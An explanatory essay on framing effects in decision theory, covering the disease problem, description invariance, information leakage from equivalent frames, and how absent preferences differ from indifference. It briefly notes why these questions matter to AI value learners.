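# Description Invariance and Absent Preferences: What Frame-Dependent Answers Show About What People Value

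## What framing effects are and what description invariance demands

A framing effect is a change in someone's choice or judgement that comes from describing the same options in different words. Each way of describing them is a frame. Psychologists have documented framing effects in hundreds of experiments, and economists and philosophers argue over them because the standard theory of rational choice rules them out. They are also a problem for anyone who asks people questions to learn what they want. If the answer changes with the wording, it is unclear which answer to believe, or whether the person had a preference at all.

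### The disease problem

Most later work starts from an example that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman devised in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and a separate group read them described as deaths.

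| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 people) | A: 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | B: 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 that none will. Chosen by 28% |
| "Die" (155 people) | C: 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will. Chosen by 78% |

Programmes A and C are the same programme described in two ways, since saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400. B and D are likewise the same gamble. It saves 200 people on average, as many as the sure programme, so a preference for either is a matter of attitude to risk. But that attitude flipped when the wording changed, and the flip needs explaining. Nobody answered both versions, so the percentages don't show that any individual student was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched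 programmes on reading the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation was prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk rather than how they should choose. In the model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life or dollar counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" presents the 200 survivors as a gain, while "die" presents the 400 deaths as a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the size of a gain or loss in value grows with the square root of the number of lives. A sure gain of 200 is then worth about 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of 600 about 8.2, so people choose the sure programme. For losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths about −16.3, so they choose the gamble. (The full theory also replaces probabilities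 with decision weights, which push the same way here.) The model concerns what changes people's answers, and a person could fit it perfectly whether or not she had a settled ranking of the programmes for the wording to distort.

The effect is real, though probably smaller than the 1981 figures suggest. Gaines reports in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025) that 36 research teams reran the problem for a project published in 2014 and found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size. Gaines put a version about the coronavirus to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 and found a gap of about 5 percentage points between his two wordings, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the other replications from that year, however, found effects at least as large as the 36 teams had, though none as large as the original.

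### Frames without gambles, and frames without losses

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, where people choose between options that differ in risk and the wording presents the outcomes as gains or as losses. In attribute framing, which is simpler, people rate one thing, and the wording names one end of a scale or the other. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give the example of a new medical treatment, which gets better ratings when people read that 85% of patients survive at least five years than when they read that 15% die within five years. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, cite the finding that people judge the quality of beef differently depending on whether the label is "75% lean" or "25% fat".

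A frame also does not have to contrast something good with something bad. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which paid either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. People had to choose between these before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The two problems offer the same overall odds (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20), yet only 42% of the second group chose the $30. The two-stage description made the $30 look certain, although the chance of winning it was only 25%. One participant in ten, drawn at random beforehand, played for real money, so the effect does not depend on imaginary stakes.

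"Frame" also has a looser use. Tversky and Kahneman applied it to the decision-maker's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's habits, norms and character. *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff 2016) distinguishes a narrow sense, the effect of how one specific decision problem is described and structured, from a wide sense that covers any way of marking out a problem or setting it in context. The dispute over rationality mostly concerns redescription, because that is the only case in which a critic can say that nothing changed except the words.

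### Description invariance and two neighbouring rules

Framing effects violate description invariance, which philosophers and some economists also call extensionality. Tversky and Kahneman write in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". More exactly, if *d* and *d′* both describe option *x*, and *e* and *e′* both describe option *y*, then a person should choose *d* over *e* if and only if she would choose *d′* over *e′*. In the disease problem, she should take A over B if and only if she would take C over D, but the rule doesn't determine which programme she should take.

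Theorists seldom state description invariance as an axiom. Anyone who models a gamble as a list of outcomes with probabilities already assumes it, because the list leaves out how the gamble was worded. Tversky and Kahneman ranked it among the most basic principles of rational choice, and many decision researchers still regard it as beyond serious question.

The rule is hard to apply because someone has to decide when two descriptions are equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman counted them as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as versions of the same problem. Critics have doubted that the disease problem passes this test even on its face, because its sure programme mentions only the survivors or only the dead, while the gamble gives both possible outcomes. McKenzie and colleagues recount that when the psychologist Anton Kühberger added the missing half in a 1995 experiment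 (200 saved *and* 400 not saved), the framing effect vanished. But in a much larger recent experiment, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, DeKay (2026) tested 1,697 people and still found a framing effect among the 477 who chose between fully described options. Mismatched descriptions did account for part of the usual effect, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

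Logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information. If "85% survive" is true, so is "15% die", but a doctor who picks the survival figure may be hinting that the treatment does well compared with the alternatives, and a patient who takes the hint is responding to evidence. Two descriptions are information equivalent only when the listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. McKenzie and colleagues argue that attribute frames commonly fail this stricter test. They do not claim the same for the disease problem, where both programmes come in the same frame and it is hard to see what hint would favour one of them. The disease problem is therefore the better case for asking what frame-dependent answers show about values.

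Description invariance is easy to run together with procedure invariance, the rule that different ways of asking for a preference should give the same ranking. Here the descriptions stay fixed and the task changes. Gold and List take their example from experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who used pairs of bets such as these:

- an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1
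- a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents

The safer $2 bet and the riskier $9 bet are both worth $1.40 on average. People tended to say they would rather play the $2 bet, but then set a higher selling price on the $9 bet. In a follow-up in a casino, 81% of those who chose the safer bet in such a pair put the higher price on the riskier one. Gold and List call this a framing effect too, because they trace it to the same faults of reasoning as the effects of changing a description. More commonly, the term covers only changes of description.

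Under a third rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option should not change how a person ranks the existing ones. Suppose people choosing between programmes A and B were also offered a third that saves 150 people for certain. It is plainly worse than A, so its presence should not affect the choice between A and B. McKenzie and colleagues note that such decoys do shift choices in experiments.

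### Preference, completeness and indifference

A preference here means a person's own comparative evaluation, in which she rates one thing above another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the term. A choice is an act, and a person can choose something without preferring it. The students had to name one programme and had no way to report a tie or a lack of preference, so each of them made a choice whether or not they had a preference.

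Decision theorists usually begin from the relation "at least as good as", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out two conditions on it. Transitivity says that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. Completeness says that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. If this holds in only one direction, the person has a strict preference, and if it holds in both, she is indifferent. A person with complete preferences therefore always either prefers one of the two options or is indifferent between them.

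If two options are exactly equal to someone, the smallest improvement to one should make her prefer it. Someone indifferent between the two programmes in the disease problem, for example, should prefer the certain one to the gamble if it saved 201 people rather than 200. Such exact ties ought to be rare among complicated options, but the disease problem allows one because its two programmes save the same number of people on average. Someone who cared only about that average would be indifferent, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that she could choose either programme under either wording without fault.

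Completeness can also fail. A person may judge neither option at least as good as the other. She then has an absent preference, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor finds them equal. Many philosophers think rationality permits this. Their reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that rationality governs the judgements people actually hold and does not require them to hold one about every pair. Most decision theorists add that it must be possible to fill the gaps without breaking rules such as transitivity.

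### Three readings of the same answers

Take a student who would choose the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die".

On the error reading, she has an underlying preference between the two programmes that doesn't depend on the frame, and one of her answers goes against it. Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape. A change of viewpoint can change which of two neighbouring mountains looks taller without changing which one is taller.

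According to the absence reading, she has no such ranking to get wrong. Her values may be too coarse to rank these programmes, or they may favour different programmes with nothing to settle the conflict. She still has to answer, and the wording tips her towards one programme. McKenzie and colleagues defend this view of many framing effects.

According to the frame-indexed reading, she has a real preference under each description. She wants to guarantee that some people survive when she thinks of people saved, and to keep the chance that nobody dies when she thinks of deaths. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that framing effects can be rational in roughly this way, though McKenzie and colleagues point out that his cases involve self-control, fairness and cooperation, and that he does not extend the account to simple risky-choice frames.

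The percentages fit all three, but which one is right matters a great deal to anyone who plans to act on them. One example is a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, answers or ratings and then acts on the result. Suppose a value learner has the students' answers and must pick a programme. Across both groups, about 47% chose the sure option.

If the error reading is right, people have a preference behind that figure, and the task is to find out which wording distorted it and by how much. Researchers cannot tell this from the answers alone, because the majority in either group could equally have made the mistake.

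If there was no underlying preference, the 47% mostly reflects how many people happened to receive each questionnaire, and it would rise if more people received the "saved" version. The system could still produce a ranking, but the ranking would come from the system, not from people's preferences. Some psychologists go further and hold that people commonly form a preference while answering, called a constructed preference, so the question partly shapes what it was supposed to measure.

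If preferences are frame-indexed, the students can have different preferences under different descriptions. The 72% and the 22% are then both accurate reports, and a system that averaged them would lose part of what the students care about. The system would still have to choose a programme, and the outbreak itself does not determine which description to use.

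## The argument that frame-dependent choice must contain an error

The error reading needs a reason to say that someone who switches programmes with the wording has gone wrong, given that neither programme is obviously the right one. Most writers on framing rely on description invariance itself for that reason. McKenzie and colleagues, who think that many framing effects involve no error, ask what the rule takes for granted. Their answer amounts to the following argument:

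1. A rational person's preferences are complete and transitive, so one of the options open to her is normally the best by her own standards.
2. Equivalent frames give her no different information that matters to the choice, so the same option is best under both.
3. She would choose one option under one frame and a different option under the other.
4. Therefore at least one of those choices would be worse than another she could have made.

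Completeness is enough when there are only two options. When there are more, transitivity is also needed to rule out loops. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have no best option, and a trader could charge her for a series of swaps that left her with the option she started with. The word "normally" allows for the rare exact tie.

The student described earlier would choose the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die". She would be making a mistake under "die" if she prefers the sure programme, and under "saved" if she prefers the gamble. If her preferences are complete, she avoids error only by being exactly indifferent, and hardly anyone who likes or dislikes risk would be. The argument is therefore valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises, in practice either completeness or the claim that the frames carry the same information.

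The argument doesn't identify which choice is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues think this is why such consistency rules appeal so much to researchers. A psychologist seldom knows which programme best fits a participant's values, but can easily check whether her two choices agree. If we assume completeness, a disagreement proves that she chose badly at least once. The proof is about how she would choose in both versions, so a student who saw only one may have seen the version in which she chose well.

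### Why the wording should not matter

The simplest defence of description invariance is that people choose programmes for their results, and the results are the same whichever words describe them. Tversky and Kahneman present as an intuition the idea that a change of form shouldn't affect the choice if it doesn't affect the outcomes. Grüne-Yanoff cites a similar statement by the economist Kenneth Arrow that a rational choice depends on the set of available options, not on its description.

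This is a good argument against treating the wording as a reason. A student who defended the gamble by pointing out that her questionnaire used the word "die" would have given no reason to choose it. But a choice made without a reason isn't necessarily an error. If her values left the matter open, the wording might settle it as a coin toss would, and tossing a coin is not an error when nothing favours either option. The appeal to outcomes therefore establishes an error only with the further premise that her values do favour one option, which is completeness again.

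The outcome also may not always stay the same when the frame changes. Jullien, in *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical*, points to a 1981 passage in which Tversky and Kahneman allowed that a frame sometimes changes how people experience what they get. A loss may hurt less, for example, if a person sees it as the cost of some benefit. The frame then affects something she cares about, which gives her a reason to take it into account. This exception covers people who live with an outcome and keep seeing it under the same frame, but it is hard to extend to a student answering a questionnaire about 600 strangers.

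Tversky and Kahneman thought description invariance needed little defence. In 1986 they ranked four rules behind the standard theory of choice under risk by how hard each is to deny. The easiest to deny was cancellation, the rule that people should ignore any circumstance in which all their options turn out the same. Transitivity came next, and description invariance and dominance were the hardest to deny. Dominance is the rule that a person should choose an option that is better in some circumstances and at least as good in all others. They listed completeness, which they called "comparability", separately as one of the theory's more technical assumptions, but critics have since made it their main target.

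Tversky and Kahneman concluded from this ranking that no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate. Theorists had responded to evidence that people violate cancellation by dropping the rule and looking for a weaker theory that could both describe people's choices and count as rational. Some had given up transitivity for the same purpose. Tversky and Kahneman argued that dropping description invariance could not produce such a theory, because framing effects are so common that an accurate description of human choice has to include them, while a theory of rational choice has to forbid them.

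Tversky and Kahneman take one example from an experiment by McNeil and colleagues on two treatments for lung cancer. Of every 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during or soon after the operation, and 34 are alive after five years. Nobody dies during radiation therapy, but only 22 of every 100 patients are alive after five years. Radiation was preferred by 18% of people when they read the figures as numbers surviving, and by 44% when they read them as numbers dying. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems a bigger change than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients at a clinic.

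Such results support the descriptive half of the claim. The normative half assumes description invariance, so the claim gives that rule no independent support. A theory of rational choice can allow any framing effects that turn out to be rational. Kahneman and Tversky also believed that people wish to obey the rule, but that is a claim about people's attitudes, which experiments can test. Even someone who accepts that a framing effect contains an error need not call the person unreasonable. Grüne-Yanoff quotes Tversky and Kahneman conceding that acting on the most readily available frame can be justified when looking for other frames takes too much mental effort.

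### A pair of choices that loses money

The strongest evidence that people can choose badly by their own standards comes from two gambles that Tversky and Kahneman put to 150 students. The students faced two decisions at once, with instructions to look at both before answering. The first decision was between:

- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 75% chance of gaining nothing

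The second was between:

- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing nothing

In the first decision, 84% of the students chose A, and in the second, 87% chose D. Prospect theory predicts both majority choices. Overall, 73% chose both A and D, while 3% chose both B and C.

Someone who holds A and D receives $240 for certain and has a 75% chance of losing $1,000, so she ends up either $240 ahead or $760 behind. Someone who holds B and C pays $750 for certain and has a 25% chance of winning $1,000, so she ends up either $250 ahead or $750 behind. The table shows all four combinations, assuming that separate draws decide the two gambles.

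| Combination | Possible results | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 25% chance of winning $240, 75% chance of losing $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25% chance of winning $250, 75% chance of losing $750 | −$500 |
| A and C | Certain loss of $510 | −$510 |
| B and D | 1/16 chance of winning $1,000, 6/16 chance of breaking even, 9/16 chance of losing $1,000 | −$500 |

Together, B and C offer the same odds as A and D, with $10 more in each outcome. For any sum of money, B and C give at least as good a chance of ending up with that much or more, which economists call stochastic dominance. They would not pay more every time, because the two 25% chances belong to different draws. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 86 students the two combinations already added up, all of them chose B and C. A further group played a modified version of the original problem for real money and made much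 the same choices as the original 150.

This case doesn't need the completeness premise. A student may have no preference between A and B, or between C and D, but she must prefer B and C together to A and D together as long as she would rather have more money than less at the same odds. The criticism also doesn't depend on two descriptions being equivalent, because it compares two different prospects, one of which is better. It identifies the bad choice, which the argument about the disease problem could not do. However, only the combination of A and D is bad. Neither is a bad choice alone, since no other combination dominates A with C or B with D.

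On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the students went wrong by treating the decisions separately and not adding up the results, although the arithmetic was easy. That error is more than a response to wording. Jullien points out that the two versions are different problems, because the first offers four combinations and the second only two of them. He adds that a change of wording alone cannot make anyone violate dominance. Dominance is a relation between two different prospects, and rewording a prospect does not produce a second one. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that violations of dominance cannot be the general reason for calling framing effects irrational, since they occur in only a few special cases.

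The gambles still bear indirectly on the disease problem. Prospect theory explains both results by the same attitudes to gains and losses, and the gambles show that those attitudes can cost people money for nothing in return. McKenzie and colleagues accept that framing effects can raise questions about rationality by revealing a method of choosing that sometimes serves people badly. They doubt that it often does so outside the laboratory, because the experimenters had to set the amounts precisely to make one combination $10 worse. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people commonly treat simultaneous decisions separately, and that in complicated cases such as investment portfolios they couldn't combine the decisions without a computer. Both views about how often the problem arises are conjectures.

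The gambles also had a presentation in which everyone saw the better answer, but the disease problem has none. Neither programme dominates the other, so clearer figures would not make either the obvious choice. Showing that the student who switches has made an error still requires both premises of the original argument.

### Three kinds of equivalence

The premise about information requires the two frames to be equivalent, and researchers have defined equivalence in different ways. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is, as with a treatment's survival rate and its death rate. Many of the pairs used in framing experiments are logically equivalent.

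Geurts, whose objection McKenzie and colleagues report, asks for semantic equivalence, or sameness of meaning. If two phrases mean the same, swapping one for the other inside a longer sentence should not change what the sentence means. The phrases in the disease problem fail this test. Saying it is good that 200 people will be saved seems to contradict saying it is good that 400 will die, although both remarks concern the same event. Geurts concludes that rationality does not require description invariance, because that would require people to treat phrases with different meanings alike.

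The test shows that "good" depends on a comparison. Saving 200 people is good compared with saving nobody, and 400 deaths are not good compared with fewer deaths. But the student has to compare the sure programme with the gamble, and that comparison is the same in both versions of the problem. McKenzie and colleagues likewise find it unclear why a difference in meaning should matter to the choice if the information is the same.

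The standard that matters for the argument is information equivalence, which two frames meet when a speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant. Sher and McKenzie (2006) introduced it in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* to complete what they saw as an unfinished account of when two frames are the same. Whether two frames meet this standard depends on who is speaking and what the listener already knows, so nobody can tell from the two sentences alone.

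### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Logically equivalent frames can convey different information because a speaker chooses between them. A doctor who knows that a new treatment keeps more patients alive than the usual one is more likely to mention its survival rate. A patient familiar with this habit can infer from the doctor's wording that the new treatment is better than the usual one, and so has a reason to rate it more highly. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

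Each step in this account can be tested by experiment. In 2003, McKenzie and Nelson tested the speaker's part by studying how people describe a four-ounce measuring cup filled with water to the two-ounce line. People were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had been full than if it had been empty. "Half full" and "half empty" were both true in either case, but people tended to mention whichever had increased, the water or the empty space.

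A speaker's opinion can also influence the wording. In an experiment by Duchon and colleagues, participants played supervisors setting a research team's budget. They gave more money when they read that 30 of the team's 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead had participants report a team's record to a manager, after reading a description of the team as either very impressive or very unimpressive. Those who had read about the impressive team were more likely to report its successes. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the person reporting thinks well of the team.

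McKenzie and Nelson also tested whether listeners use such habits. Their participants imagined someone describing a glass of water after the amount had changed, and then judged whether the glass had started full or empty. Those who read "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had started full than those who read "half full". The results were similar for "1/4 empty" versus "3/4 full" and for "3/4 empty" versus "1/4 full". People usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is the more unusual phrase and the stronger hint, and participants did draw firmer conclusions from it than from "half full". In a medical version, participants were more likely to infer that an old treatment had a lower survival rate when they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate than when they read that it had a 50% mortality rate.

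Participants in these studies might have guessed what the experimenters were looking for, so Sher and McKenzie observed people who did not know the purpose of the experiment. Each participant sat in front of two clear plastic cups, one full of water and one empty. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started full. The effect also appeared with other amounts, for example when the experimenter asked for a "1/4 empty" cup instead of a "3/4 full" one.

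These experiments show that speakers give hints and that listeners notice them, but not that the hints cause framing effects. Perhaps people feel better about a treatment described with "survive" because that word has more pleasant associations than "die". Psychologists have traditionally explained attribute framing this way.

Leong and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in 2017, using a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots" in the previous season. McKenzie and colleagues describe the first of their two experiments, which had three groups:

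- The first group read one of the two descriptions and rated how valuable the player would be to a team. Those who read "made" gave higher ratings, which is the usual framing effect.
- The second group read one of the descriptions and estimated how a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" tended to think that typical players score less often.
- The third group read that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, so they saw no one-sided frame. Each of them also received one second-group member's estimate of typical shooting, as background information.

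The third group showed the framing effect too. Its members rated the player more highly if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" than if it came from someone who had read "missed". All of them had seen both words, so the associations of one word cannot explain the difference. What people infer from a frame is therefore enough to produce the effect, though associations may also have contributed in the first group.

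In their second experiment, Leong and colleagues examined how framing works when people have little need to infer anything. Someone who knows a lot about basketball already knows whether 40% is a good record, and the more people knew about the sport, the smaller the framing effect was. The same participants also rated a medical treatment after reading either how many patients survived or how many died. That framing effect was equally strong at every level of basketball knowledge, so the experts weren't generally resistant to framing. This fits the leakage account well, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment because people who can judge a record for themselves may have less use for any cue, including a pleasant association.

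Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied framing effects in a different kind of sentence, running two preregistered experiments with 1,593 people in total. In the first, people read a report on school mathematics which stated either that girls do as well as boys or that boys do as well as girls. Readers tended to credit more natural talent to the group named second, as if it were the standard for the other. People who did better on a separate test of inferring such implications were more likely to show this effect.

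Their results also point to a limit on what leakage can justify. A frame is, first of all, evidence about the speaker. In the mathematics example, readers inferred a stereotype from a report that the two groups performed equally well. When the sentences touched on a stereotype, readers who said the sentences had influenced their judgement were less affected, which suggests that people can notice an implication and not accept it. Whether it is reasonable to follow a hint depends on whether the speaker is likely to know something the listener does not, as a doctor choosing between "survive" and "die" usually does.

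In an experiment, a random draw decides who reads which frame, so the frame carries no information about the treatment. But participants read the sentence as they would in ordinary conversation, where the inference they draw from the frame would usually be sound. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, compare this with a visual illusion. Two drawn tabletops have the same dimensions on the page, but one looks longer and narrower because the drawing suggests that it extends into the distance. A real table that looked like that would very probably be longer. One patient, who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it through surgery forty years later, judges the drawings correctly because he has trouble seeing depth.

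McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose a different test of consistency, which is whether a preference changes in step with the beliefs a frame produces, rather than whether it stays the same across frames. If a speaker's words carry relevant information, it would be an error to ignore them. A patient passes this test if she hears that 85% survive, comes to believe that the treatment is better than the usual one, and rates it more highly for that reason. Her values can be complete and stable throughout, since only her beliefs about the treatment have changed.

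### Whether the disease problem tells people everything

The leakage experiments concern attribute frames. For the disease problem, critics have asked whether people understand the sure programme differently in the two versions. In Kühberger's experiment, the framing effect vanished once the sure programme was fully described, which suggested that people were responding to what the usual wording leaves out. Grüne-Yanoff suggests they might do so because a description that mentions only the survivors can sound like a recommendation, and someone who takes it as one has a reason to choose the sure programme.

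Mandel argues that people naturally take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. The sure programme might then save 300 or 400, which makes it better on average than the gamble. The other version, read in the same way, means that at least 400 people will die, so the sure programme saves at most 200 and the gamble is better on average. Someone who read both versions like this could choose the sure programme in the first and the gamble in the second without inconsistency, because she would be thinking of two different sure programmes.

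Both explanations predict that the effect will disappear when people are given a full description. If at least 200 people are saved and at least 400 are not, the numbers add up to 600, so each must be exact. DeKay's finding that an effect persists with full descriptions is therefore evidence that neither explanation is complete.

McKenzie and colleagues give another reason for doubt, since people also respond to frames when they gamble for money. Jullien restates two problems from Kahneman and Tversky (1979) in euros. In one, you have just received €1,000 and must choose between a sure gain of €500 and a 50% chance of gaining €1,000. In the other, you have received €2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of €500 and a 50% chance of losing €1,000. In both, the safe option leaves you with €1,500, and the gamble leaves you with €1,000 or €2,000 at equal odds. People tend to take the sure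 gain in the first problem and the gamble in the second. It is hard to believe that they read "a gain of €500" as "at least €500", and the phrase leaves nothing out.

As Jullien points out, the two money problems in this reply describe different situations, because one begins with a gift of €1,000 and the other with a gift of €2,000. They count as equivalent only if people should care about the total they end up with and not about gains and losses along the way. Economists usually assume this, but someone who minds losing money she already has could reasonably disagree. The money problems still make the "at least" reading much less plausible as a general explanation of risky-choice framing, but they are a less clear case of pure redescription than the disease problem.

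Leakage does not yet resolve these difficulties because, as McKenzie and colleagues concede, the evidence for it does not extend to risky choices. Speakers must have reasons for preferring one frame to another, and those reasons must also give the listener a good reason for her choice. In the basketball case they do, since a speaker who mentions the shots a player made probably thinks he shoots well. In the disease problem, "saved" describes both programmes, so leakage could explain the result only if an official's decision to talk about lives saved were a sign that certainty is the better policy, and a decision to talk about deaths were a sign that the gamble is. McKenzie and colleagues know of some suggestive findings, but nobody has established both halves of this pattern. The lung-cancer experiment raises the same difficulty, because a single frame covers both treatments there too. Unless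 someone finds such a pattern, a defence of the student who switches programmes has to rest mainly on challenging the other premise, that rational preferences are complete.

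## Having no preference, and how it differs from indifference

A critic who rejects completeness can say that the student who switches programmes lacks a preference between them, rather than being indifferent. In both cases she could reasonably pick either programme. But if one programme improved slightly, an indifferent student would now prefer it, while a student who lacked a preference might still lack one.

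### The small-improvement test

If someone is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one will make her prefer it, but if her preference is absent, she may still prefer neither after a small improvement. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg may well not make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she was never indifferent between the egg and the album, but had an absent preference, which Thornley calls a preferential gap.

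The test relies on transitivity. If she is indifferent between the egg and the album, and prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, she must prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she doesn't, either she was not indifferent or her preferences aren't transitive. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that someone who is sure of completeness can conclude instead that transitivity fails.

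*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example of how the test could misclassify indifference as a lack of preference. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two. Adding two lumps to the one-lump cup improves it for her, but she is still indifferent between it and the two-lump cup. The test would therefore class her preferences as incomplete, although they are complete and intransitive.

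That explanation depends on differences too small to notice, so it doesn't fit the egg and the album, which nobody would confuse. Raleigh is right that the test alone cannot prove incompleteness. But the usual case against framing effects assumes transitivity as well as completeness, so a critic who gave up transitivity to keep completeness would give up part of her own theory. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly when such examples reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the examples need not show any obstacle to choosing rationally.

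Completeness is also a strong assumption about prices. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, imagine someone who values a mug at between $5 and $10. If her preferences were complete, there would be one price, exact to a fraction of a cent, above which she would prefer the money and below which she would prefer the mug. Decades earlier, the economist Robert Aumann made a similar objection in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He described someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble that gives coffee with a 75% chance and tea with a 25% chance, but prefers the gamble when the chances are swapped. She may be unwilling to name the odds at which she would switch, and Aumann did not consider this irrational.

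### A worked example with two attributes

McKenzie and colleagues give an example in which the gap has a definite size. Suppose someone choosing a flat scores each one for location and then size, so that (5, 5) is a flat with 5 points for each. A point for location matters to her between two and three times as much as a point for size, and her values don't fix the ratio more precisely. If the ratio is *w*, a flat's total is *w* × location + size.

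| Weight on location | (5, 5) | (4, 6) | (4, 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 2.5 | 17.5 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 19.5 |

The flat at (5, 5) beats the one at (4, 6) by *w* − 1 points, which is at least 1 for every weight she accepts, so she prefers the flat at (5, 5). Its lead over the one at (4, 7.5) is *w* − 2.5, which is negative at a weight of 2 and positive at a weight of 3, so her values do not rank those two flats.

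A small improvement to either flat doesn't change this. If the first improves to (5, 5.1), its lead becomes *w* − 2.4, which still runs from −0.4 to 0.6. If the second improves to (4, 7.6), the first flat's lead becomes *w* − 2.6, which runs from −0.6 to 0.4. Either flat would need an extra half point of size to settle the choice. Someone whose weight was exactly 2.5 would be indifferent between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), and even the smallest improvement to one of them would settle the choice for her.

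Someone who watched this person choose could still fit a single weight to her choices. With a weight of 2.4, for example, (5, 5) scores 17 and (4, 7.5) scores 17.1. This scoring never contradicts a preference she has, but it also ranks flats that she does not rank. Aumann proved that much of standard utility theory survives in this weaker form without completeness. A utility function can still give a higher number to whichever of two options a person prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference.

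### What happens to the error argument

Suppose an advertisement stressing location leads her to take (5, 5), and one stressing size leads her to take (4, 7.5). Her choice depends on the frame, but neither flat is worse by her standards. The argument for error depends on the same option being best under both frames, and here no option is best under either. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, her choices can then vary with the wording without being mistakes.

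This defence covers only options that her values leave unranked. If the emphasis on size led her to take (4, 6) over (5, 5), she would be choosing a flat that scores lower at every weight she accepts. So Sher and McKenzie treat a framing effect on a single choice as harmless only if the person does not take an option that her values definitely rank below another.

In the disease problem, a student might care both about making sure that some people survive and about keeping a chance that nobody dies, without having decided how much each matters. She might then have no preference between the two programmes, even if the sure one saved 201 people instead of 200. If she were indifferent at 200, the extra person saved would be enough to make her prefer the sure programme. Indifference can therefore excuse switching between the programmes only at the exact numbers Tversky and Kahneman used, whereas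 having no preference can excuse it over a range of numbers.

### Imprecise values, conflicting values and unfinished calculations

The flat example is a case of value imprecision, in which a person's values are too coarse to settle some comparisons. McKenzie and colleagues think this is common, and *Choices Without Preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) reports an experiment that gives some evidence for it. Business school undergraduates saw a picture of a university mug. One group gave the amount above which they would take money rather than the mug, and another gave the amount below which they would take the mug. If each student had one exact price at which the money and the mug were equally good, the groups' averages should have been about the same, but they were $9.50 for the first group and $7.36 for the second.

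Neither of these groups imagined owning the mug, so reluctance to give up a possession can't explain the difference. Sher and colleagues think the students were avoiding commitments in a range where they had no definite valuation. They compare this with an earlier Italian study by Bonini and colleagues, where people on average put the shortest "tall" man at 181.5 cm and the tallest "not tall" man at 160.5 cm. The mug result fits imprecise values well, but students with exact prices might also have left a margin when asked for a cutoff.

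In value conflict, a person accepts two ways of evaluating her options and has no principle for deciding between them when they favour different options. The standard example is a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis, as a citizen ought to, and staying at home to support his mother, as a son ought to. Both judgements may be definite, so making his values more precise would not help him decide.

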